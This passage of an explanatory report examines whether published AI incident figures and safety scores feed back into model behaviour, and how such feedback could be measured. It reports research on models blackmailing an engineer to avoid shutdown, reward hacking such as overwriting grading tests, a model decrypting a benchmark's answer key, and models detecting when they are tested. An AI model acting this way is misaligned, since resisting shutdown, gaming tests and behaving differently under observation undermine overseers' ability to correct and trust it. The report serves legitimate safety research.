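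This would be a self-fulfilling effect, and part of it could be real progress. Training on questions from actual users can make a model more helpful, but it can also tailor the model to what visitors to one website tend to ask and which answers they prefer.

### Harm that benchmarks do not measure

Even a real improvement on a safety test may prevent few incidents if most harm happens in ways the test does not cover. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. More than 85% came from the OECD's monitor, and the rest from two other databases. For each incident, they chose the one failure that seemed most directly responsible.

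| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

In one case, a 14-year-old boy formed an attachment to a companion chatbot over several months and died by suicide. A safety test that checks one answer at a time could miss this kind of harm, because each message might look acceptable by itself. In another case, a school's weapon detection system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a pupil. The software's mistake had serious consequences because the police acted on it.

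If published safety scores led developers to halve the number of incidents in which the model's own behaviour was the main failure, the total on these figures would fall by 98, or about 7%. Someone who looked only at the total might conclude that the scores had achieved almost nothing, even though the models had become much safer in the way the tests measured.

That calculation is rough. The incidents come mostly from news reports, which cover sudden and shocking events more than slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot. The researchers agreed only moderately when they classified failures independently, and they treat those results as provisional. They also did not compare the incidents with the benchmark scores of the models involved, so their study cannot show whether models with higher safety scores cause less harm.

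Classifying each incident by one main failure may also understate what better models could prevent. In 2023, pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues classify this as misuse, but an image model that refused to undress real people would have stopped it. Publishing a test of how often image models refuse such requests could therefore reduce incidents counted as misuse in the table.

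## Can AI models themselves respond to what is published about them?

Case counts have no direct effect on a virus, so publishing them can slow an epidemic only if people act on them. Developers, however, train language models on huge amounts of web text, including descriptions of how earlier models behaved, so a published result could change a later model even if nobody at the company acted on it. Experiments show that text about AI behaviour can change how a model behaves, but none of them tests the effect of publishing a rate or a score.

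### How a report could reach a model

Suppose a company reports that its chatbot lied in 30% of tests. Newspapers and blogs discuss the figure, and programs that collect training data from the web copy the articles. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a new model learns to predict the next word of this text. To do that well, it has to predict that the AI systems in these articles lie. In post-training, the developer trains the model to behave as a helpful assistant. If post-training doesn't cover some situation, the model may still follow the pattern in the articles and lie.

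Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", a term they took from an essay by the Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner. A misaligned model is one that acts against the intentions of its developers or users. Turner described the effect as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Publication could also be self-defeating, for example if reports of lying led the developer to add more honesty training.

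Any effect through pretraining takes a long time to appear. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic published with the model, the public web text in its training data ended in May 2025. The model came out in February 2026, but a score published in June 2025 could not have reached it through pretraining. A model that can search the web, however, may find reports about itself at any time.

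### Documents that describe cheating

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether describing a behaviour is enough to make it more common. They used an AI model to write two sets of documents about reward hacking, which means gaming the measure of success instead of doing what the user wanted. One set, of about 150 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process), described a fictional Claude that often cheated like this. The other, of about 92 million tokens, described a Claude that never cheated. Neither set contained demonstrations of cheating.

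Hu and colleagues trained several models on documents about either a cheating Claude or an honest one, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. One task was to write a persuasive phone review, where exaggerating the phone's features counted as cheating. The largest model cheated in 4.7% of tasks without the extra training, 9.1% after training on the documents about cheating and 3.5% after training on those about honesty. The figures for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. However, one fairly large model cheated no more after training on the documents about cheating, and the researchers could not explain why.

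Realistic post-training removed most of this effect. Before post-training, the Haiku model trained on the documents about cheating tried in 0.09% of cases to overwrite the tests that graded its code, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary model. Afterwards, its rate was zero or close to zero. Small increases in milder forms of cheating remained, some too small to distinguish from chance. Hu and colleagues applied each type of post-training separately, and expected the full sequence used for a commercial model to remove more of the effect.

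But an effect that was no longer visible could return. In another experiment, models reasoned very little about how to maximise their reward after post-training. Hu and colleagues then trained them in an artificial setting that rewarded cheating. All the models cheated more, and those that had earlier trained on the documents about cheating reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

### Models trained from scratch on different text

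Hu and colleagues added documents to models that had already finished pretraining, whereas Tice and colleagues trained models from the beginning so that they could vary what the models learned about AI throughout. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model used ordinary web text, and another used web text with most of the text about AI removed. Others had extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced dangerous choices and behaved either badly or well.

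The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the rows marked "at the end", the researchers added the extra documents only in the last 1% of pretraining and used about a tenth as many.

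| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 1% | 15% |

The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence of self-fulfilling misalignment. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the extra documents may only have made the model's answers more random. The rise also disappeared on a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. The 74% is better evidence because it is well above the 50% expected from guessing. On the second set of questions, that model still chose the misaligned action 68% of the time.

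When documents about bad behaviour had appeared throughout pretraining, post-training reversed their effect, and the model then chose the misaligned action less often than one trained on ordinary web text (27% against 35%). Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. When the documents came at the end of pretraining, their effect survived post-training, and the model chose the misaligned action more often (46% against 35%). The same kind of text can therefore make misaligned behaviour more or less common, depending on when the model trains on it.

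Documents about good behaviour had the largest lasting effect. One reason to discount this is that the researchers had written thousands of documents for each of the main questions, describing an AI that made the right choice in a similar situation, which comes close to teaching the answers. But the share of misaligned answers also fell from 40% to 6% on the questions without matching documents, so the models had learned more than the specific answers. More general stories had much less effect. One set consisted of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion.

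The comparison between the first two rows is the closest to real life because it shows the effect of everything the web already contains about AI. Before post-training, removing most of that text lowered the misaligned share by 14 percentage points. After post-training, the difference was 4 points, or 10 if the instructions described the model as an AI assistant. The removed text included decades of science fiction and many kinds of technical writing, so published statistics can only have been a tiny part of it.

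Tice and colleagues could do only one training run for each version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their post-training was also simpler than what large companies use, and it dealt mostly with misuse by users rather than the kinds of choices in the test.

### Why Claude attempted blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which an AI model, working in a fictional company, learned that it was about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's own models did this.

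The researchers considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model was acting by itself and sending emails. With little training for that situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. This fits the explanation, because safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves and not how other AIs do.

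Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on invented stories about admirable AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The stories were not about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of documents about these principles lasted through reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards good responses. The effect was therefore more durable than most of those Hu and colleagues found.

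Anthropic blamed its models' blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). In the experiments, stories of AI behaving well reduced blackmail, but that doesn't establish the claim, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. To test the claim directly, Anthropic would have to remove the dark stories from pretraining and see whether the blackmail stopped. Even if the claim is right, it is about fiction, not test results.

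### What a statistic would add

All of these studies changed the amount of text that portrayed AI in a certain way, but not the published numbers. To measure how strong the feedback is, researchers would have to train identical models on the same articles with different figures in them, such as 5%, 30% and 80%. Until they do, nobody knows whether a model trained on reports of a 30% lying rate would lie more than one trained on reports of a 5% rate. It might not, because both sets of reports describe an AI that lies.

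A score also gives much less detail than the documents in these experiments, which explained at length what an AI did and why. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on thousands of examples in which an AI simply refused to misbehave reduced misbehaviour in tests like the blackmail one from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A headline that a model passed 97% of safety tests gives no reasons, so it would probably improve behaviour less than the stories did.

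### A few reports among trillions of words

One objection is that a handful of reports would be too small a share of the training data to affect a model. The documents that Tice and colleagues added throughout pretraining made up 1% of the text. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that share would be 150 billion tokens, or about 115 million articles of a thousand words each. No incident count or safety score has received that much coverage.

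Discussion adds to the amount of text about a report, since one result can lead to news stories in many languages, forum threads, lecture notes, and further papers that test the same thing. Smaller amounts of text have also had measurable effects. Hu and colleagues saw most of the change in cheating after about 59 million tokens, and Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour with 14 million tokens of stories. Those amounts correspond to roughly 45,000 and 11,000 articles of a thousand words each, and a famous result could prompt that much writing.

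This reply is only partly convincing, because the researchers added those documents in a concentrated block after ordinary pretraining, whereas news articles are scattered throughout the training data. The results from Tice and colleagues suggest that this timing matters a great deal. They also leave open whether a fixed amount of text can influence a model of any size, or whether the amount has to grow with the rest of the training data. People may also leave out the statistic when they repeat a story, as few who retell the blackmail story mention how often it happened.

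Published test material can affect a model's behaviour by entering its training data, though in one real case the effect was limited. Anthropic had released about 150,000 transcripts from a 2024 experiment in which researchers told Claude that a fictional chicken company called Jones Foods was involved in its training. The transcripts got into the pretraining data of Claude Opus 4 without the instructions that explained the fiction. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, an early version sometimes wrote as if it had orders to protect Jones Foods and to dismiss concerns about animal welfare, mostly when a prompt used the experiment's unusual format or raised a similar subject.

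After several small experiments, Anthropic concluded that the transcripts were very unlikely to have changed the model's behaviour more broadly. Extra training largely removed the false memories, but the later system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still has a section on them. The transcripts were raw test material in a distinctive format, which a model can pick up more easily than a percentage in a news story.

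Some people think the risk is already a reason to publish less. In response to the study by Hu and colleagues, the forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* recommends limiting public discussion of AI threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic, but supports openness about the rest. Incident counts and safety scores would rarely fall into those categories, and the evidence so far gives little reason to withhold them.

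### When a model recognises the test

Publication can spoil a test even if it does not change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic could no longer rely on related tests for Claude Opus 4 because of the leaked transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by experimenting on models that had finished pretraining before the blackmail test became public.

A model can also identify a test while taking it. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that the model recognised BrowseComp, a published test of finding information online, and decrypted the answers. Anthropic later lowered the model's score slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Safety tests are a larger worry, because a model that recognises one might behave better than it otherwise would. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that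 in about 29% of the transcripts from a behavioural audit, there were signs inside the model that it was considering whether it was being tested.

Models can also assume that they are being tested when they are not. The blog post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro often did this. If a model treats everything as a test, its test scores may be a fair guide to its ordinary behaviour, but they become misleading when it can tell tests from ordinary use.

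Models with similar scores on the blackmail test can behave differently elsewhere. Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test, according to The Next Web (2026). The slightly earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to zero. But Anthropic had trained both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in very different situations, far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. Much of the fall in Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was therefore a score effect, while Opus 4.5's improvement extended beyond the test.

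### Markers and filters

Since 2022, researchers have tried to keep tests out of training data by adding a "canary string" to each test, a long random code that appears nowhere else. A developer can search for the code and discard any page that contains it. Anthropic now adds such codes to the transcripts it releases.

Canary strings work only if developers use them to filter their training data. *Reasons to care about canary strings* lists five models that could reproduce one: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model could not guess such a code, so the training data for these models must have included pages containing it. Those pages may not have included the test questions, because people also put the code in blog posts about testing.

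Google has chosen to remove text that contains known test questions rather than filter by canary string. A commenter on the post with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that this method is stronger because it catches copies of the questions even when someone has removed the canary string. According to the post, however, it misses other material that developers would want to exclude. A developer could use both methods, as the commenter would prefer, since each catches material the other misses.

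Neither method would stop a model from learning about published results. A newspaper article about a blackmail rate usually contains no code or test questions, so both filters would let it through. Tice and colleagues filtered by subject instead, which removed about 9% of the documents in their pretraining data. Adding documents about good behaviour worked better and did not require removing any.

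Another approach is to hide the questions from the developer. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which outside organisations test a Gemini model on confidential questions inside a cryptographic "box", so that Google cannot see them and train later models on them. This would make the scores easier to trust, but once published, the scores could still end up in future training data because anyone could write about them.

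## When can the feedback be ignored, and how would one find out?

A reader can ignore the feedback from a published statistic when its effect on the outcome is much smaller than the errors already present. Nobody has measured how strong this feedback is for an AI incident count, but a rough estimate is often enough to decide whether it matters for a particular purpose.

### Four factors

Feedback strength is roughly the product of four factors. Reach is the share of the harm that comes from people or companies who see the number. The belief factor is how much their estimate of the danger rises when the number rises by 1%. The action factor is how much their risky conduct changes when that estimate rises by 1%, and it is negative if they take more care. The outcome factor is how much the harm changes when risky conduct changes by 1%. The values in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

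| Factor | Epidemic | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Belief | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Action | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Outcome | 1 at first, 5.9 after six generations | 1 |
| Feedback strength | −0.06 at first, −0.35 after six generations | −0.03 |

Suppose the published case count is 10% higher than it would otherwise have been. People responsible for 60% of infections see it, think the danger is 5% greater and cut their contacts by 1%. Infections in the next generation are then 0.6% lower. If people keep this up, the reduction compounds to about 3.5% after six generations.

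Suppose an AI incident count is 10% higher, and the developers responsible for 40% of incidents see it and raise their estimate of the danger by 2.5%. If they then cut their risky conduct, such as letting a chatbot answer questions about drug doses without a check, by 0.75%, total incidents fall by 0.3%, and the fall does not grow over time.

Most AI incidents, such as wrong doses, do not cause further incidents, so their outcome factor is near 1. Attacks that people copy are an exception. If each attack inspires half an attack on average, and those inspire others at the same rate, preventing one attack prevents two in total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so the outcome factor is 2. The factor can also be below 1. If half the people refused by one image generator switch to another, it is 0.5.

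The action factor can be positive for some readers. A fraudster who reads that deepfake scams are common may conclude that the scams are profitable. If a count reaches both fraudsters and the platforms that could stop them, the overall feedback strength is the sum of their responses. That sum could be close to zero even if each response is large, because the two can offset each other.

Multiplying averages can mislead when the factors are related. Suppose one company causes 80% of incidents and ignores the count, while four small companies cause 5% each and cut their incidents by 0.5% for every 1% rise in the count. After a 1% rise, the average cut across the five companies is 0.4%, but total incidents fall by only 0.1%. The estimate should therefore weight each company's response by the harm it causes.

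One small factor can be enough to show that the feedback is weak. If the companies that have ever looked at a count account for only 5% of incidents, and none of the other factors exceeds 1, the feedback strength cannot exceed 0.05 in either direction.

### When the feedback is small enough to ignore

In a statistics blog post, *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, Jessica asked when it is worth estimating how people will respond to a prediction. She noted that the 2020 paper that introduced performative prediction does not address this. It assumes the response matters and shows how to deal with it.

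Whether the feedback can be ignored depends on what the reader wants to know. A simple rule is to multiply the feedback strength by the change in the published number and compare the result with the existing error. One example is a fairly strong feedback of −0.2 in a database that records about 30 incidents a month.

Suppose the published monthly count has just risen from 30 to 33. The feedback lowers next month's count by 0.2 for each of the 3 additional incidents, or 0.6 in total. A count that averages 30 typically varies by about 5.5 from month to month even if nothing about AI changes, so someone forecasting next month's count can ignore the feedback.

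Suppose that over five years the count has risen from 30 incidents a month to 90. If the published number had stayed at 30, there would now be 12 more incidents a month (0.2 × 60). An analyst who compares the first year's average with the last year's has a random error of only about 3.2 incidents a month, because averaging over 12 months removes much of the noise. The feedback is nearly four times that error, and an analyst who ignored it would put the underlying rise at 60 incidents a month instead of 72.

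Averaging does not remove every error. If editors recorded 5% of incidents in the first year and 6% in the last, the better recording would account for 15 of the final 90 recorded incidents a month, slightly more than the feedback would, so an analyst would have to allow for both.

Forecasts of AI incidents currently have such large errors that feedback is rarely the main problem. Abraham and colleagues used three statistical methods to forecast deepfake incidents over the following 12 months, and got 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month. The lowest and highest forecasts differ by 13.8 a month. With a feedback strength of −0.2, the published number would have to change by 69 a month to move the outcome by that much. The database had recently averaged about 13 incidents a month.

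The rule assumes that people respond smoothly, but they don't always. As Jessica points out, a small update to a model can make its users stop trusting it and decide everything themselves. Similarly, if legislators have promised an inquiry once a count reaches 1,000, the step from 999 to 1,000 could matter more than the previous hundred incidents. Anyone who applies the rule should first check whether a threshold like this is close.

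### Accurate warnings about pupils in Wisconsin

A prediction can be accurate, reach the right people and still have little detectable effect. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a system that estimated each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. From 2012 the state gave schools these scores and a label of low, moderate or high risk for each pupil. A high-risk label was meant to prompt the school to help the pupil, so that the prediction would not come true.

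The system ranked pupils well. Of about 215,000 pupils, 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. But this does not show what effect the labels had, because pupils labelled high-risk would have been less likely to graduate even without the label.

To isolate the effect of the label, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. These pupils had nearly the same predicted chance of graduating, but one group was labelled high risk and the other moderate risk. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (margin of error −2.0 to 11.6). Changing the label from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both ranges include zero, so the labels may have had no effect.

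They could also be valuable. About 11% of pupils received a high-risk label each year, or roughly 7,000 in a year group of 65,000. If the label raised each of those pupils' chances of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, about 340 more would do so each year. The state's overall graduation rate would rise by only about half a point, which someone forecasting that rate could ignore, but the extra graduates would matter in deciding whether to keep the system.

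About two thirds of districts used the system regularly, and the estimates exclude districts that did not log on at least once a year, so a lack of readers does not explain the weak result. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. We therefore cannot tell whether schools did little for these pupils (a small action factor) or gave them help that did not work (a small outcome factor). For the same reason, anyone who tests the effect of publishing AI incidents should record what companies do, as well as how many incidents follow.

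The Wisconsin scores also show why forecast errors are poor evidence of feedback. The scores were consistently too low, as they would be if the predictions were self-defeating. For example, white pupils with a predicted graduation chance of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. But this 45-point gap is far larger than any effect of the label consistent with the comparison at the cut-off. Pupils with much lower scores might have responded more strongly to the label, but a badly calibrated model is the likelier explanation.

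### Rearranging search results

In online search, by contrast, the feedback is strong and researchers can measure it quickly. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, recruited 85 people to install a browser extension. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the first three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. It made any changes in about 40 milliseconds, too fast for people to notice. Over five months the researchers collected more than 45,000 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

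The result that Google ranked first received 43% of clicks when it stayed there and 24% when the extension moved it to second place, a fall of 44%. In third place it lost more than half its clicks. The 66% in the earlier calculation of Google's power over a shopping site combines the effects of moving the result down and placing advertisements and shopping boxes above it. That figure comes from the 3% of searches in which a shopping box appeared.

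Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so a search engine that judged its ranking by clicks would have found support for several different rankings. Google's order was not arbitrary, since its preferred result got more clicks in first place than the others did when they were put there. But clicks alone would have greatly exaggerated how much better that result was.

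The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone. The method also assumes that rearranging the results of one search does not change how a person behaves in the next, which is partly why Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept the changes small. An earlier experiment on Bing, in the European Commission's case against Google, had to stop after a week because users noticed the worse results.

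This kind of experiment isn't possible with a single incident count, because everyone sees the same total. To test the count's effect, a publisher has to split it, for example by company, type of harm or region, and treat the parts differently.

### Publishing some figures and not others

The most reliable test is to choose at random which figures to publish. *Clearing the Air* (Greenstone and colleagues, 2017) registered a trial that gave industrial plants in Maharashtra, India, star ratings based on their emissions of fine particles. The researchers assigned 79 plants to have their ratings published on a website, 40 to receive them privately, and another 79 to a control group. Comparing the private group with the control group shows the effect of learning one's own rating, and comparing the public group with the private group shows the effect of other people seeing it.

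The trial later grew to 700 plants, about half of which had their emissions publicised through a website, advertisements and press briefings. EPIC's *Information Disclosure to Improve Environmental Regulation* dates the start of the scheme to June 2017, but J-PAL's *Increasing the Transparency of Environmental Regulation in India* still lists the results as forthcoming. Even a well-designed trial can therefore take too long to help a publisher who must decide soon.

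Public reporting has already been studied in hospitals. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a review of 27 studies, found positive results in 14. But *Exploring the transparency mechanism and evaluating the effect of public reporting* notes that few such studies assigned groups at random. In one study with a comparison group, a new policy took effect partway through.

In one randomised trial in Ontario, researchers published report cards on hospitals' treatment of heart patients. According to *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance*, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack were 2.5% lower with the report cards (margin of error 0.1% to 4.9%). Deaths from heart failure and the overall measures of how hospitals treated each condition did not change significantly. If the report cards had no effect and these four results were independent,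 there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one would look significant. The trial is therefore only modest evidence that publication saved lives.

Random assignment works less well for AI companies because there are few of them. If ten developers cause most incidents and a trial publishes figures for five, one unusual company could decide the result. The other five may also respond. After the workplace safety press releases described earlier, employers that the agency had not named improved too. A similar improvement in a trial would shrink the difference between the two groups and make publication look less effective than it was.

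A staggered release avoids some of these problems. A database's operators could divide its incidents into 12 types of harm and begin publishing totals for one more type each month, in random order. Every total would eventually be published, and until then researchers could compare the published types with the unpublished ones. Anything that affected all types equally, such as a general rise in the use of AI, would not distort the comparison.

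Publishers who name companies only above some error rate can use the method from Wisconsin and compare companies just above that rate with those just below it. But this takes a lot of data. The estimated effect of Wisconsin's high-risk label was based on 1,888 pupils near the cut-off and still could not be distinguished from zero.

When random assignment is impossible, researchers can compare named companies with similar unnamed ones, if they test both before and after publication. Gender Shades lacked such a comparison. Suppose a named company's error rate falls from 30% to 10%, while an unnamed company's falls from 32% to 22%. The estimated effect of publication is 10 percentage points, not 20, because the named company would probably have improved by 10 anyway. Researchers should also choose the comparison companies before they know the results, and check that both groups were improving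 at the same speed before publication.

### Sealed forecasts and unpublished series

A forecaster can test for feedback by keeping some forecasts secret, which makes them private predictions in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense. Suppose the forecaster predicts next year's incidents for 40 combinations of harm and region, publishes 20 of the forecasts chosen at random, and has an independent organisation keep the other 20 sealed until the year ends. If outcomes match the sealed forecasts on average but fall 8% below the public ones, publication probably reduced incidents.

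The draw that decides which forecasts are published has to come after the forecasts are made, because a forecaster who knew which ones would be public might adjust them. Sealing a second forecast of an outcome that already has a public forecast would not work. The public forecast may have changed the outcome, so a gap between that outcome and the sealed forecast could come from feedback or from an ordinary mistake.

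An unpublished parallel series can help show how much publication changed behaviour and how much it changed only reporting. Suppose the published count of a company's chatbot errors falls by 20% after newspapers start to report it, while errors in a confidential sample of conversations, checked by an outside auditor, fall by 2%. Most of the fall in the published count is then a reporting effect. For evaluation scores, the hidden and fresh tests described earlier allow the same comparison.

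A confidential series about the same company does not show what would have happened without publication, because the company also saw the published figures. Estimating that requires a company or type of harm whose figures stay unpublished. Managers will try to improve the confidential figures too if they expect them to leak or if a regulator reads them.

### How long a test would take

The simplest test compares the average monthly count before and after publication begins. The AI Incident Database recorded about 30 incidents a month in 2025. Suppose incidents happen independently of each other at a steady rate, which statisticians call Poisson variation. If the average is a before publication and b afterwards, the number of months needed on each side is about

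n = 7.85 × (a + b) / (a − b)².

The 7.85 comes from two common conventions, a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall of 10%, from 30 to 27, the formula gives 7.85 × 57 / 9, or about 50 months on each side, so the test would take more than eight years.

| True fall in incidents | Months on each side, steady rate | Months on each side, with a straight-line trend |
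|---|---|---|
| 5% | 204 | about 800 |
| 10% | 50 | about 200 |
| 20% | 12 | about 47 |
| 50% | 2 | about 7 |

The periods in the last column are longer because a gradual decline looks much like a sudden drop in the middle, so separating them takes about four times as much data. The database's real trend is also steep enough that, at its growth rate from 2024 to 2025, it would offset a 10% fall in incidents in less than three months.

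A comparison series can remove a trend both series share, but it adds its own noise. With an unpublished second series of 30 incidents a month, detecting a 10% fall takes about 97 months on each side. This is twice as long as with a steady rate, but half as long as with a trend and no comparison series.

The test takes even longer if reports cluster. One news story may lead editors to find a dozen similar cases, and the count then varies more than it would if incidents were independent. The time required is proportional to the variance of the count divided by its mean, which is 1 for Poisson variation. In their detailed analyses, Abraham and colleagues give 1.2 for driverless car incidents and 1.85 for deepfakes, which would raise the 50 months to 60 and 92. Elsewhere in the same paper they give 12 to 14 for both. Those higher figures may come from an earlier analysis that counted by the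 date of the news reports, but if they were right, the test would take at least 600 months on each side.

A larger count shortens the test. With 435 incidents a month, the peak in the OECD's monitor, the formula gives less than four months to detect a 10% fall. But the formula allows only for random variation. A change in the monitor's software or in the amount of AI news could easily move the count by 10% in that time, and it would be impossible to identify the cause from the count alone, however large it was.

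Most tests of a realistic length would therefore miss a moderate effect. With 12 months on each side and a steady rate, the chance of detecting a true fall of 10% is 28%. Only an observed fall of about 14% or more would count as significant, so a significant result would overstate the true fall. Even the 13% reduction in injuries at American mines would take about 29 months on each side to detect in a series of this size.

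Failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. If the average stayed at exactly 30 for the 12 months before publication and the 12 months after, the margin of error would still run from a 15% fall to a 15% rise. Researchers should report that range instead of writing that publication had no effect.

Abraham and colleagues compared driverless car incidents in the six months before and after each of 17 events, such as fatal crashes and new regulations, and found no significant changes. The test could hardly have detected a fall, because the database had averaged only about 0.6 of these incidents a month, or roughly four in six months. Even if an event had ended such incidents completely, a drop from four to none would not have been significant, since chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight.

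### What withholding data costs

If publication prevents harm, delaying it for a test allows some of that harm to happen. Suppose a database with 30 incidents a month publishes half its totals now and the rest after a year, and publication reduces incidents by 10%. The delay allows about 18 additional incidents (15 a month × 12 months × 10%), though their severity matters more than their number.

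That test would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the effect, which is too little to justify 18 extra incidents. A longer delay would make the test more informative but would also lead to more incidents. Withholding data is easier to justify when the publisher does not know whether publication helps, as with reports of new attacks, where a delay could prevent harm by keeping others from copying them.

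Delaying publication of incident figures for a trial would do some harm whether or not companies respond to them, because buyers use the figures to choose products and researchers use them to find common faults. A trial should never delay a warning about a specific danger, and the company responsible should always receive its own results immediately. The trial would then have no control group of companies unaware of their own results, so it could measure the effect of publicity but not the effect of a company's own knowledge.

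A publisher can avoid most of these drawbacks by publishing every figure but publicising some more than others. A database could put all its totals online and choose at random which ones to send to journalists, investors or large customers. Judging by the American mines, whose safety records were already online, the extra publicity could have a measurable effect. The trial would not measure the effect of keeping a figure secret, but most publishers are only deciding how widely to announce theirs.
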